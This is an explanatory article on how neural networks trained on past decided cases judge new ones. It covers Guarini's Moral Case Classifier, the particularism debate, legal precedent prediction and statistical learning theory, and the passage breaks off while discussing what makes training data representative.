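# How networks trained on past cases judge new ones, and why the training cases must be representative

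## What is learned precedent-matching?

Learned precedent-matching judges new cases by their similarity to past ones, and training determines what counts as similar. A developer collects cases that people have already decided, trains a neural network on them, and then uses the network to judge new ones. The past cases can be court rulings, benefits office decisions, or a philosopher's verdicts on invented stories. For this purpose, a neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training goes through the decided cases repeatedly, adjusting the weights slightly each time to bring the network's output closer to the decisions people made.

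Learned precedent-matching doesn't require anyone to write down why one case resembles another. This is useful because people can often classify cases confidently without being able to state a rule that fits them all. It is also a weakness, because the network can judge a new case only by what its weights encode from past cases.

### The Moral Case Classifier

The philosopher Marcello Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, described a network small enough to show every part of this procedure. His Moral Case Classifier sorts stories into permissible and impermissible. In each story, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, and most stories add motives, consequences or both. A story in which Jill kills Jack to make money counts as impermissible, but one in which she kills him in self-defence and to protect innocent people,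 many of whom survive as a result, counts as permissible.

A case is a described situation of this sort. Its features are the items in the description (who acts, whether it is a killing, the motive, the result), and its label is the verdict, which the network handles as 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible. Guarini used 326 cases. Guarini's companion paper in the journal *Topoi* reports that 59 were used for training (the training set) and 267 for testing (the test set). Generalisation means correctly labelling cases outside the training set, so only results on the test set can show it.

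The vocabulary has six motives and eight consequences. If every selection from them made a case, sensible or not, the input could describe 65,536 cases: two ways of assigning roles to Jack and Jill, two actions, and 2^14 selections. Even this toy world has far too many possible cases to train on them all. Every training case had at least one motive or consequence, but some test cases had none. One of these was "Jack kills Jill", which the network classified as impermissible.

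The network has eight input units, 24 hidden units, one output unit and a context layer of another 24 units. A case enters one phrase at a time, each phrase as its own list of eight numbers. The hidden units compute 24 values from the phrase, the context layer keeps a copy of those values, and the copy feeds back into the hidden units along with the next phrase. In the usual notation for such a simple recurrent network,

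h_t = f(W x_t + U h_(t−1)), y = g(v · h_T),

where x_t is the phrase at step t, h_t the 24 hidden values after it, and y the output after the last phrase, T. The weights are W, U and v, and f and g are fixed functions that keep the values within bounds. By the last phrase the hidden values carry a summary of the whole case. Since phrases arrive in sequence, their order can affect the verdict. Guarini and Benko (2016), in *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence*, compared a network with such order effects to one without them, and the one with order effects did better at learning and at tolerating noise.

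Guarini trained networks in two ways. In straight training, the target stays at zero until the case is complete. In subcase training, the network receives targets while the case is still coming in, so it trains on parts of cases as well as whole ones. Subcase training was far better. It was faster wherever both methods worked, and it succeeded with some networks that straight training could not train.

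Guarini (2006) presented the first of these networks in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* and cautiously concluded that nontrivial classification "might be possible". Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, reports that this network was trained on 22 cases and was "relatively good" on 38 further ones. He adds that such a network could acquire a bias for or against one sex unless Jack and Jill did exactly the same permissible and impermissible things in the training cases.

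The later network's clearest result concerns people who free themselves from an imposed burden. The training set had four cases in which someone gained this freedom by killing, all labelled impermissible, and four in which someone gained it by allowing a death, all labelled permissible. The test set had 33 of each, and the network classified all 66 as Guarini intended. Eight training cases were enough for this, but the task was easy because the action and the burden alone determined every answer.

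### How the hidden units come to hold a measure of similarity

The 24 hidden values for each of the 326 finished cases are the coordinates of a point in a 24-dimensional space. Guarini gave the network no information about which cases were alike, so the arrangement of these points is a by-product of learning the labels. Two cases that share phrases pass through the same weights and so end up with partly the same hidden values, while training moves cases that need different outputs apart. As a result, cases that are alike in the respects that mattered for the training labels tend to lie close together.

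To see the arrangement, Guarini used principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The cases split cleanly along the first such direction, with the permissible ones on the left and the impermissible ones on the right. Cases generally lay further right the more they involved killing, revenge or the suffering of many innocents. Self-defence, relief of extreme suffering and freedom from an imposed burden moved a case to the left.

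One case, which draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Thomson, fits the picture less neatly. You wake up in hospital to find that kidnappers have connected you to a famous violinist, who will die if you disconnect yourself in the next nine months. Thomson argued that if you may walk away, abortion after rape is also permissible, since in both situations force has made one life depend on another. Some people object that walking away lets the violinist die, whereas abortion kills. Guarini chose labels to match that objection, labeling it permissible to let someone die to escape a burden but impermissible to kill for the same reason.

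In case C, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, which spares her nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network labeled the case impermissible, as intended. But its hidden-unit values for C were closer to those for the permissible cases than to those for the impermissible ones.

"Nearer" here refers to Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the mean of a cluster while allowing for the cluster's spread. For a point x, a cluster mean μ and a covariance matrix S (which records how widely the cluster extends in each direction), it is

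D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)).

A made-up example in one dimension shows why the spread matters. One cluster has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and another has a mean of 10 and a spread of 4. A point at 4 is closer to the first mean, at a distance of 4 compared with 6. But when each distance is divided by that cluster's spread, the point is 4 spreads from the first mean and only 1.5 from the second.

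Guarini explains the mismatch by the two stages of the calculation. The weights leading into the hidden units determine where a case lies, and at that stage C's motive and consequences, which had appeared in many permissible training cases, outweighed the killing. The weights from the hidden units to the output then reversed that balance. A network of this kind can therefore produce a verdict that conflicts with its internal ranking of similarities. How much C shows is less certain, because its nearness to the permissible cases, unlike its label, depends on the choice of distance measure, and Guarini grants that another measure may turn out to be better.

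### Did the network learn principles?

Guarini built these networks to test an idea in moral philosophy. Generalists hold that moral thinking rests on principles, while particularists give cases the leading role. *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011) describes this as a second-order dispute about how to understand ethical reasoning, in which the two sides can agree on every actual moral question.

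Moral principles can be total or contributory standards. A total standard has no exceptions, so if killing is wrong and Jack killed Jill, Jack did wrong, whatever else is true. Under a contributory standard, a feature always counts in the same direction. Killing always counts against an act, for example, but other features may outweigh it. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, rejects both kinds of standard. When Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith challenged him to explain how anyone could then learn right from wrong, Dancy suggested that perhaps a neural network could learn from cases and judge new ones without containing any moral principle.

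Guarini argues that his network is easiest to understand as having contributory standards, implicit in its weights. He tested features separately. The network classified a killing on its own as impermissible. He then replaced the action with a meaningless input that had never occurred in training, so that the case amounted to "Jill does something or other to Jack, and freedom from an imposed burden results." The network classified this as permissible. Killing therefore seems to count against permissibility, and freedom from a burden for it. Adding either feature to a case also moves it in a regular direction in the network's hidden space, which would be hard to explain if the two fused into an indivisible whole whenever they occurred together.

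More generally, a learner can judge new combinations of features only if each feature has some standing tendency to count for or against a verdict. Suppose instead that a feature's force were set afresh in each case. A learner trained on one case with features 1 and 2, and another with features 2, 3 and 4, would have no basis for judging a case with features 1 and 4. Like a lookup table, it could only repeat old verdicts.

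Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, had already doubted whether Dancy could account for degrees of similarity, and the *Topoi* paper gives an example. A man stuck in the mouth of a cave blocks the only way out for a group of people. In one version they must kill him to escape, in another they must seriously wound him, and in a third they need only ask him to make an effort. The killing is morally more like the wounding than like the request. That ordering makes sense if the killing still counts against the act even when saving the group outweighs it, but it would be hard to explain if saving the group meant the killing no longer counted at all.

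A defender of Dancy could reply that his position is moderate, since he allows a feature a default tendency that other features can cancel or reverse. On Guarini's account, Dancy denies that any manageable list could state when this will happen, and he denies any necessity in the default tendencies themselves. Default tendencies would be enough to explain the network's generalisation and its orderly hidden space. Telling them apart from contributory standards would require cases in which a feature changes direction, and there are few of those among cases of killing and allowing to die. Promising is a better example, since a promise that one cannot possibly keep may give no reason at all. Guarini says he has not analysed the network far enough to know whether its features strengthen or weaken one another.

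The tests on single features can also be challenged. Dancy denies that a feature's effect in isolation shows its effect alongside other features. Guarini's reply is to remove only the competing reasons and keep the background conditions on which a reason depends, but this assumes that no competing reason is also a background condition. Subcase training may also have helped produce the result, since its verdicts on incomplete cases could have taught the network to give a fragment such as "Jack kills Jill" a value of its own. Guarini claims only that the network was never *directly* trained on such cases, which leaves room for this indirect effect.

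A further question is what counts as a principle. Paul Churchland's essay *Rules* draws on computational neuroscience to describe moral knowledge as a skill that people need not hold as sentences. *Mind, morals, and reasons* (1996) uses research on networks to argue that moral knowledge can be general without consisting of exceptionless rules. Guarini's view is similar. He allows that features may have strong tendencies that mathematics can describe but that no one could list in words briefly enough to reason with. He thinks such a finding would not fully vindicate either camp.

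The experiments are strong evidence against the extreme view that a feature's force in old cases has no bearing on its force in new ones, but much weaker evidence against Dancy's view. The extreme view is the one that matters for learned precedent-matching because, if it were true, no training set would help, however large or well chosen. If a feature's force carries over by default but sometimes doesn't, the method can work, though it will make mistakes in the cases where the force doesn't carry over.

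### Precedents in the weights and precedents on file

After training, the network no longer needs the 59 cases and keeps no record of them. Their influence is spread over the weights, and the network cannot identify the precedent behind an answer. Wallach reports that the first version could not derive a principle or give a rationale for its classifications, and that Guarini considered being able to do so essential for more developed moral machines.

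Other systems store their precedents and look them up. *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* describes a program that represents a dilemma as a list of explicit statements, such as who is directly responsible and whether a harm is the means of preventing a worse one, and decides by analogy with stored cases. *GENETH* presents a system that derives principles from cases on which ethicists agree, and those cases can further justify a machine's actions. Such a system can show which precedent it used, and a critic can respond that the differences outweigh the similarities. It can also add a new precedent by storing it, whereas a network needs more training. However, somebody must decide which statements to record and how to compare them, which a network learns through training.

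The two designs can be combined. In *What About the Precedent*, Valvoda, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 7,627 cases of the European Court of Human Rights to predict which articles of the human rights convention the court would find violated. One network received only the facts of the new case. Two others also received the outcomes of the precedents that the judges had cited, one with the facts of those precedents and the other with the judges' arguments. The contrast comes from an old dispute in legal theory over which part of a precedent is binding. Lord Halsbury thought it was the judge's reasoning, and Arthur Goodhart thought it was the facts taken together with the outcome.

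When the network had only the new case's facts, the remaining uncertainty about the outcome was 2.99 nats (a unit of information based on natural logarithms, where zero means certainty). Giving it the precedents' facts lowered this to 2.81 (a 6 per cent reduction), and giving it their arguments lowered it to 2.68 (10 per cent). The precedents therefore provided information that the network had not learned from thousands of training cases. These results may slightly overstate the method's benefit, because the judges chose the citations while deciding the case that the network had to predict. Their choice hints at the outcome, and a system predicting an undecided case would have to find its own precedents without that hint.

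### Three ways for a case to be new

A test case is one that is not in the training set, and it can be new in different ways. It may be a *new instance*, which is another example of a familiar type. New instances hardly arise in Guarini's network, because two real killings for money would be entered as the same string of phrases and receive the same output. The closest equivalent is a story in which Jack and Jill swap places. For a network that reads full court judgments, new instances are normal, because no two judgments have the same wording.

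It may instead be a *new combination*, in which familiar features occur together in an unfamiliar way. Guarini's test set draws on a fixed stock of phrases, so it mainly tests this kind of novelty. The bare killings are also new combinations, because each part is familiar and only the absence of motive and consequence is new.

A *new kind* of case contains a feature or type that was absent from the training cases. Guarini's example is autonomy. Descriptions of a rape and an enslavement may share no phrases, but both acts violate a person's power to direct their own life. A network without that concept has no basis for placing the two cases close together. Adding "violates autonomy" to the descriptions would not help by itself, because the network has not been trained to respond to that phrase. Guarini suggests using a separate system to infer such hidden features and training the network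 further on some cases that mention them, though he calls the proposal sketchy.

The meaningless input given in place of an action was also new in this sense, but the network still produced a verdict because an output unit always yields a number. A 1 or a −1 looks the same whether the verdict has many close precedents or none.

Whether a case is a new kind or only a new combination of familiar features depends on how it is described. The first case about enslavement is a new kind for a system whose features are the names of acts, but it may be only a new combination for one whose features include autonomy, force and consent. Whoever chooses the features before training therefore decides much about which cases can be new kinds of case for the system.

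### Agreeing with the deciders and being right

"Correct" has had two meanings so far. A correct judgment can be one that agrees with what the people who decided the precedents would say, or one that is actually right, because the act really was permissible or the law really did require the claim to fail. Test sets measure the first kind of correctness. *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* acknowledges this and has its artificial agent aim at behaviour consistent with the training set.

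Guarini's 66 burden cases show that the two standards can give very different results. The network made no mistakes by the first standard. Anyone convinced by Thomson will think it misjudged some of the 33 killings, but those mistakes come from the position behind the labels, which the network reproduced faithfully. More training cases from the same source would only have made it repeat them more reliably. Guarini takes no side on abortion, and the network's test score doesn't show which side is right.

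In law the two standards are closer. Where precedent binds, consistency with earlier rulings is part of what makes a ruling right, and Valvoda and colleagues note that courts seldom overrule themselves. When a court does overrule a precedent, it decides that agreeing with the earlier judges would be a mistake.

People also revise their verdicts by comparing cases, as Thomson invites them to do. Guarini found in a 2006 paper that a network without principles had more trouble reclassifying cases than classifying them. Case C suggests how a revision might begin. Someone whose sense of similarity resembled the network's would call the killing impermissible, feel that it was much like acts he permits, and perhaps change his mind. But that similarity cannot show that the change would be an improvement, because it comes from the same 59 labels as the verdict it conflicts with. If those labels were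 mistaken, the similarity may be misleading too.

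## Why can a network be right about a case it has never seen?

A network can be right about cases it has never seen if those cases come from the same source as the training cases and the learning method favours the kind of rule that the deciders' labels follow. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a rule fitted to some examples works on new ones, makes both conditions precise.

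### Training error and true error

In this theory a rule is anything that assigns a label to every possible case, so a trained network is a rule. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the standard definitions. The training error of a rule h is the share of the m training cases that it labels wrongly:

training error = (number of training cases with h(x) ≠ y) / m,

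where x is a case and y its label. The true error is the probability that h wrongly labels a random case from the target population, which is all the cases the system will have to judge in use:

true error = P(h(x) ≠ y).

"Wrongly" here means differently from the deciders.

A developer can calculate the training error but not the true error, which depends on cases nobody has decided yet. To connect the two, the theory assumes that training cases and future cases are independent draws from one distribution, and everything in this section depends on that assumption. "One distribution" means that each kind of case is as likely to turn up in future as it was when the training cases were collected, and that the deciders would label it the same way. "Independent" means that no draw affects another. Forty claims from one factory's closure would break that condition, because they are nearly the same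 claim. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the theory's assumption a substantial one about the uniformity of nature, and de Wynter (2020), in *An Algorithm for Learning Smaller Representations of Models With Scarce Data*, points out that at least part of it fails in many natural problems.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a benefits office describes each claim by ten yes/no features, such as whether the claimant applied on time. Let H be the set of rules the learning method can choose from, and suppose one of them labels every claim correctly. The method picks any rule in H that makes no mistakes on the m training cases. Call a rule bad if its true error is above some tolerance ε. The method can pick a bad rule only if one happens to fit all m cases.

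A bad rule labels a random case correctly with probability below 1 − ε. Since the draws are independent, it labels all m correctly with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits every training case is at most |H|e^(−εm). Keeping this below a chosen risk δ requires

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

If ε and δ are both 0.05, the office will have a rule with at most 5 per cent error unless its sample was unlucky, which happens at most one time in twenty. If the correct rule is a conjunction (a list of conditions, all of which a claim must meet), each of the ten features must be present, must be absent or doesn't matter. That gives 3^10 = 59,049 candidate rules, and m ≥ (10.99 + 3.00)/0.05, so 280 claims suffice.

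If any rule is allowed, there are 2^1024 candidate rules, because ten yes/no features make 1,024 possible claims and each could be granted or refused. The formula now gives about 14,260 claims, almost fourteen times the number of different claims that exist. This is an overestimate. If all 1,024 claims are equally common, about 3,070 random draws would include about 95 per cent of them, and a lookup table would then have an error of about 5 per cent. But a learner that allows any rule is only a lookup table, so it has no basis for judging claims it has not seen.

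Real officials are inconsistent, so there may be no perfect rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats the perfect-rule case as a sharper version of a more general bound, which in its usual form is

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²).

With this many cases, every rule in H probably has a training error within ε of its true error. The conjunctions require about 2,935 claims, roughly ten times as many as before, because measuring an error rate to within five percentage points is harder than catching a bad rule making one mistake.

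Both guarantees concern the average error over the target population. A type of claim that makes up 1 per cent of that population has a 6 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 280. A rule that misjudges every claim of that type can still meet the 5 per cent target.

### What two precedents can settle

A learning method's inductive bias is its preference for some rules over others that fit the training cases equally well. Considering only conjunctions is a strong inductive bias, as a small example shows.

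Suppose the office has granted two claims, which agree on five features and differ on the other five. The first claim cuts the 59,049 conjunctions to 1,024, because a rule that grants it must either require each feature to be as it was in that claim or ignore it. The second cuts them to 32, because a rule that grants both claims must ignore the features on which they differ. All 32 remaining rules grant every claim that has the five shared features. There are 32 such claims, and the office has decided only two of them, so the two precedents also settle the other 30.

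If any rule were allowed, not just conjunctions, the same precedents would not determine the decision on any unseen claim. Exactly half of the rules that fit the precedents would grant the claim, and half would refuse it. This would be true even if the office had decided 1,023 of the 1,024 possible claims.

If the office actually grants claims that meet *either* of two conditions, no conjunction reproduces its practice, so the restriction may make some of the 30 verdicts wrong. Sterkenburg and colleagues separate the error that comes from choosing badly within H from the error that remains because even the best rule in H is poor. The mathematics limits the first kind, but limiting the second depends on what people know about the subject. More generally, the "no free lunch" theorems say that every learning method does badly on some problems.

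Even a suitable bias doesn't settle every case. If a new claim lacks one of the five shared features, 16 of the 32 remaining rules grant it and 16 refuse it. The network's answer would then depend entirely on which of those rules it favors. In Guarini's networks, features tend to count the same way from case to case, which is a bias of this sort.

### Why counting rules explains so little about networks

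The formula gives an absurd result even for Guarini's small network. The network has 792 weights, in sets of 192, 576 and 24. If a computer stores each weight as a 32-bit number, there are 2^25,344 possible networks, and the formula requires about 351,000 training cases. Only 65,536 cases can exist in Guarini's simplified setting, and Guarini used 59 of them.

It is hard to argue that training can reach only a small part of this enormous set, which would make the effective H much smaller. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image-recognition networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then trained the same networks on the same photographs with random labels. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. Networks that could reach only simple rules should have failed, because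 random labels have no pattern to learn.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

These figures are for training without the usual methods of discouraging overcomplicated rules. Those methods raised the Inception network's accuracy on the true labels to about 89 per cent, but they were not the reason it generalised.

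A bound that depends only on the size of H must hold for both the true and the random labels. With random labels, the gap between training and test error was about 90 percentage points, so no such bound can guarantee a smaller gap for the true labels. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the standard measures of a rule set's size, including the best known, the VC dimension, could not explain the networks' success.

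The table also contains evidence for inductive bias. The three networks are similar in size and all reached 100 per cent training accuracy on the true labels, but their test accuracy ranged from 52 to 86 per cent. The two better ones are convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to every part of an image. That suits photographs, because a cat can appear anywhere in the frame.

A network of this kind could also fit a court's records if someone had decided every case by rolling dice. A perfect fit to the precedents is therefore no evidence that the network will judge new cases well, but success on cases it wasn't trained on is evidence. If the developer stops changing the network before testing it, the test concerns a single rule, so |H| = 1 and the first formula gives ln(20)/0.05, or 60 cases. If the network judges 60 cases drawn at random from the target population without a mistake,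 that is good evidence that its error rate is below 5 per cent, however large the network is. Guarini had 66 burden cases, but he composed them himself, so they are not a random sample from any target population. Such a test also doesn't explain why the network succeeded.

### Preferring simple rules without excluding complex ones

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the random-label results never required a new theory. A learning method can choose from an enormous set of rules and still favor the simple ones among those that fit, a tendency he calls a soft inductive bias. His example is a curve built from powers of x up to the 150th, with a penalty that grows with the power. The method returns a straight line when the points lie on one, because higher powers would increase the penalty without improving the fit. It still uses those powers to fit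 pure noise. Wilson also reproduces the results for partly random image labels without a neural network, using a Gaussian process, which judges new inputs by their similarity to old ones.

The mathematics replaces the size of H with a weight P(h), which someone assigns to each rule before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

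A rule that takes b bits to write down in a code fixed in advance can be given a weight of 2^(−b), so simple rules can have large weights. With 10,000 training cases, no training errors and δ = 0.05, a rule that takes 100 bits has a true error of at most 6 per cent, and one that takes 1,000 bits at most 19 per cent. For a rule that takes 10,000 bits the limit is 59 per cent, which is worse than tossing a coin. Writing down 10,000 random yes/no labels takes about 10,000 bits, so the bound is of no use for a rule that fits random labels. It can still be useful for real labels, which a much shorter rule may fit.

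Developers can train a network, compress the file that stores it and put the compressed size into the formula. Wilson cites a calculation of this kind that put an upper bound of 16.6 per cent on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) instead measures complexity by the features that a trained network has learned, and reports guarantees orders of magnitude tighter than those based on the number of weights.

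Researchers disagree about where the preference for simple rules comes from. One possible source is the training procedure. *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (2025) found that networks trained in larger steps, or on smaller batches of examples, tended to divide the possible inputs into fewer regions. Wilson thinks the training procedure helps but isn't essential. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fit the data. Those networks generalised about as well as normally trained ones.

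Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, explain mathematically how that can happen. Suppose a small network, w units wide and d layers deep, would reproduce the correct labels. A large network, W units wide and D layers deep, can imitate the small one in a vast number of ways, because many settings of its weights give almost the same outputs. Among all the settings that fit the training cases, these good imitations greatly outnumber the settings that generalise badly. The error of a randomly chosen one therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to

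w × d × W × D / m,

leaving out constants and logarithms. A network 1,000 units wide and ten layers deep has about nine million weights. If a network ten units wide and three layers deep would do the job, the product above the line is only 300,000. The result survives some wrong labels in the training set, though the guarantee weakens as their number grows. That matters for case records, which contain mistaken decisions. It is still a result about a method nobody could run on a large network, and it assumes that a small network would do. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) adds that small networks are not quite the same as short programs, and leaves open whether the preference extends to short programs in general.

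Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that networks may prefer simple rules but ask why this preference should make the networks accurate. The older theorems apply to sets of rules, and a small set gives a guarantee even if every rule in it is complicated. The new explanations appeal to the simplicity of a single rule, which depends on the language used to write it, since a rule that is long in one language can be short in another. The preference for simple rules is an assumption about the problem at hand, although the name "Occam's razor" makes it sound like a general principle of good reasoning.

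Their objection doesn't invalidate Wilson's bound, because an unsuitable code makes the bound loose but not false. A developer who gets a low figure can rely on it as long as new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. The bound doesn't explain why the data that people care about so often have short descriptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several answers, including that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them.

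That answer fits administrative cases well, because officials describe claims in the categories that their rules use, and the rules must be short enough for them to apply. It is less certain that it fits moral cases. A particularist such as Dancy would deny that any manageable list of conditions reproduces our moral verdicts, and if he is right, a preference for short rules could be the wrong bias for moral cases.

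### Judging by near precedents

A judgment on a new case might also be sound because the case resembles a past one, an explanation closer to how lawyers talk about precedent. The nearest-neighbour method gives a new case the label of the most similar stored case. This works where a stored case is close to the new one and labels change gradually as cases become less similar.

To make this exact, let p(x) be the probability that the deciders would grant claim x, and suppose that p changes by at most L for each unit of distance between cases. If the nearest precedent x′ is at distance r, the probability that its label differs from the one the deciders would give x is

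p(x)(1 − p(x′)) + (1 − p(x))p(x′) ≤ 2p(x)(1 − p(x)) + Lr.

The first term on the right comes from the deciders' inconsistency, which would remain even if the precedent were identical to the new case. The second comes from the distance between the precedent and the new case. Suppose the deciders would grant claims like x only 2 per cent of the time, L is 0.5 and the precedent is 0.1 away. The first term is then 3.9 per cent and the second 5 per cent, so copying the precedent is wrong at most 8.9 per cent of the time.

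Kernel methods let many precedents vote instead of one. They compute

f(x) = a₁k(x, x₁) + a₂k(x, x₂) + … + a_m k(x, x_m),

where k measures the similarity between the new case and each stored one, and the numbers a₁ to a_m, fixed by training, determine how strongly each precedent counts and in which direction. In the simplest kernel methods a person chooses k in advance. A neural network learns it. Its earlier layers turn a case x into a list of values φ(x), and its last layer adds those values up with weights. If one holds φ fixed and fits the last layer with a penalty on large weights, the result is exactly a kernel method with k(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′). Wilson considers this ability to learn a measure of similarity to be much of what sets neural networks apart. Two photographs of faces turned at the same angle may differ in almost every pixel, but a network trained to estimate the angle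 can represent them as nearly the same.

Ignoring irrelevant features makes it easier to match a new claim to a precedent. Suppose each claim has 30 yes/no features, all equally likely to be present or absent, and the office has 280 precedents. If every feature counts equally, the closest precedent will typically differ from a new claim in seven or eight features. Now suppose only five features affect the decision and training has taught the network to ignore the other 25. Those five features can combine in only 32 ways, so each combination will have about nine precedents on average, and the chance that a new claim has none is about 1 in 7,000. So even a claim with a new combination of all 30 features will almost certainly match a precedent on the five that matter. But if training has taught the network to ignore a feature that matters, it will treat claims that differ in that feature as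 alike.

### What happened when there was no matching precedent

In *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, Joseph Blass and Kenneth Forbus tested how much a nearby precedent matters. Their program extends an earlier one called MoralDM. It compares explicit statements about each case and is not a neural network.

Blass and Forbus used eight dilemmas in four pairs. In one pair, a bomb is about to kill nine people in a restaurant. In the first version, someone could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one person. In the second, someone could throw a person onto the bomb. Most participants in an earlier psychological study accepted the first action and rejected the second, and Blass and Forbus took the majority view as correct. The difference follows the principle of double effect, which permits harm as a side effect of preventing a greater harm but forbids it as the means. For each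 dilemma, three of the other seven were matches, with the same structure and answer, and four were confounds, with the opposite answer, including the nearly identical dilemma from the same pair.

The program judged each dilemma using every possible selection of precedents from the other seven. None of its four versions found the correct answer when the precedents included no match, but all were right close to 100 per cent of the time when there was a single match. A larger library may therefore have helped mostly by making a match more likely. The chance of at least one match is 43 per cent with one random precedent, 71 per cent with two, 89 per cent with three and 97 per cent with four.

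Extra precedents could also reduce accuracy. One version retrieved individual cases by their surface resemblance to the new one. It was almost always correct with four precedents but only 75 per cent correct with all seven, because it retrieved misleading cases instead of the matching ones. Another version first merged similar precedents into a template that kept what they had in common. This gave less weight to details such as bombs and trolleys, and the version performed as well as one that compared the new case with every precedent.

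When the program failed, it gave no answer, because a consistency check stopped it from giving a wrong one. A network would still have given a verdict. The experiment is also tiny, and all eight dilemmas depend on one principle. It shows that a near precedent helps when someone has already described the cases in the right terms.

### Must a network memorise rare cases?

If near precedents matter this much, a type of case with only one training example poses a problem, because that example may be the only guide to an unusual kind of claim or may be a clerical error. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argues that a learner often has to memorise such examples to come close to the best possible accuracy. Here, a network has memorised a case if it labels the case correctly after training on it but probably wouldn't have otherwise.

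The argument depends on how many rare types there are. Suppose an office has 1,000 training cases, and 200 rare types of claim each make up a thousandth of the target population. About 74 of those types will appear exactly once in the training set, and together they account for about 7 per cent of future claims. A network that treated every one-off as noise would have to apply the rules for common types to all those claims, and those rules may not suit them. A network that memorised the examples could get many of the claims right, if it treated new claims of the same type as similar. Memorising cannot help with the rare types missing from the training set, which make up about another 7 per cent.

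Memorising errors harms a network's predictions, but the harm may be small. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe work on simpler models in which the fitted rule splits into a smooth part, which does the predicting, and narrow spikes, which fit the odd training cases and barely affect anything else. A memorised mistake then causes errors only on cases very close to it. Memorising also makes the training error useless as a measure of quality. If the deciders are so inconsistent that even the best rule is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a network that fits every training case has a training error of zero but a true error of at least 10 per cent.

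Feldman's argument is persuasive when there are many rare types of case and their labels are mostly reliable. It is weaker when one-off cases are mainly mistakes, since memorising them would do more harm than good. Feldman's concern with examples that occur once also differs from the usual worry about memorisation in language models. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that traces the privacy risks of memorisation mainly to passages that recur in the training text.

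### Is every new case an extrapolation?

Researchers including Randall Balestriero, Jerome Pesenti and Yann LeCun have argued that learning from data with many features is always extrapolation. If that meant every new case was far from all the old ones, a network could not judge new cases by similar past ones.

Under a geometric definition, a new case is an interpolation if it is a weighted average of training cases, and an extrapolation otherwise. A weighted average must at least lie between the lowest and highest training values on every feature. With 1,000 training cases, a new case has about a 0.2 per cent chance of falling outside that range on any one continuous feature. With 1,000 independent features, about 86 per cent of new cases fall outside the range on at least one. Being a weighted average is a much stricter condition than staying within these ranges, so with many features almost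 every new case is an extrapolation in this sense.

This is true, but whether a case requires extrapolation is a poor guide to whether the judgment will be sound. With yes/no features, a new combination is never a weighted average of other combinations, even if there are only ten features. The 30 claims that two precedents settled were therefore all extrapolations, yet all 30 verdicts were correct if the office's rule was a conjunction. Interpolation can also fail. If an office has decided claims only from people aged 20 and 80, a claim from someone aged 50 lies between its precedents but is close to neither.

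Wilson uses "extrapolation" to mean prediction far from the data, which is the more useful sense here. He notes that a network can learn to estimate a face turned at 60 degrees after seeing only faces at quite different angles, because it has learned which differences between faces matter for the task. How far a new case is from the training cases therefore depends on the measure of similarity the network learned in training. That measure can only reflect distinctions that come from the training cases or from the method's own bias.

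## What makes a set of training cases representative?

People disagree about how a set of training cases must relate to the target population to be representative. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, call "representative" a suitcase word because it holds several meanings. A developer who calls a training set representative may mean that it has the right proportions, that it leaves nothing out, that its cases are typical, or that nobody picked them.

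### Miniatures, coverage, typical cases and unselected cases

The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller listed the meanings of "representative" in four papers published in 1979 and 1980. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) applies their list to machine learning.

One kind of representative training set is a miniature of the population, with the same proportions. If 5 per cent of claims to a benefits office come from seafarers, so do 5 per cent of the training cases. The Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær had such a miniature in mind when he proposed sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895. No sample smaller than the population can match it in every respect, so somebody has to choose which features to match. Matching each feature separately isn't enough, because the combinations can still be wrong.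 If half of all claimants apply late and half have children, a training set can match both proportions and still contain no late claimant with children.

Coverage requires at least one case of every relevant kind, in any proportions. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compare it to Noah's Ark.

A typical case is a good example of its kind, like the cases in a law textbook. When people choose cases for being typical, their ideals can influence the choice. For *Middletown*, their 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, Helen and Robert Lynd wanted a city "as representative as possible" of American life. They also preferred one with few Black or foreign-born residents, which they admitted was unusual for an industrial city, and they left Muncie's Black residents out of their results. Typical cases also give a network little information about where the boundary between two labels lies, because they are far from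 it.

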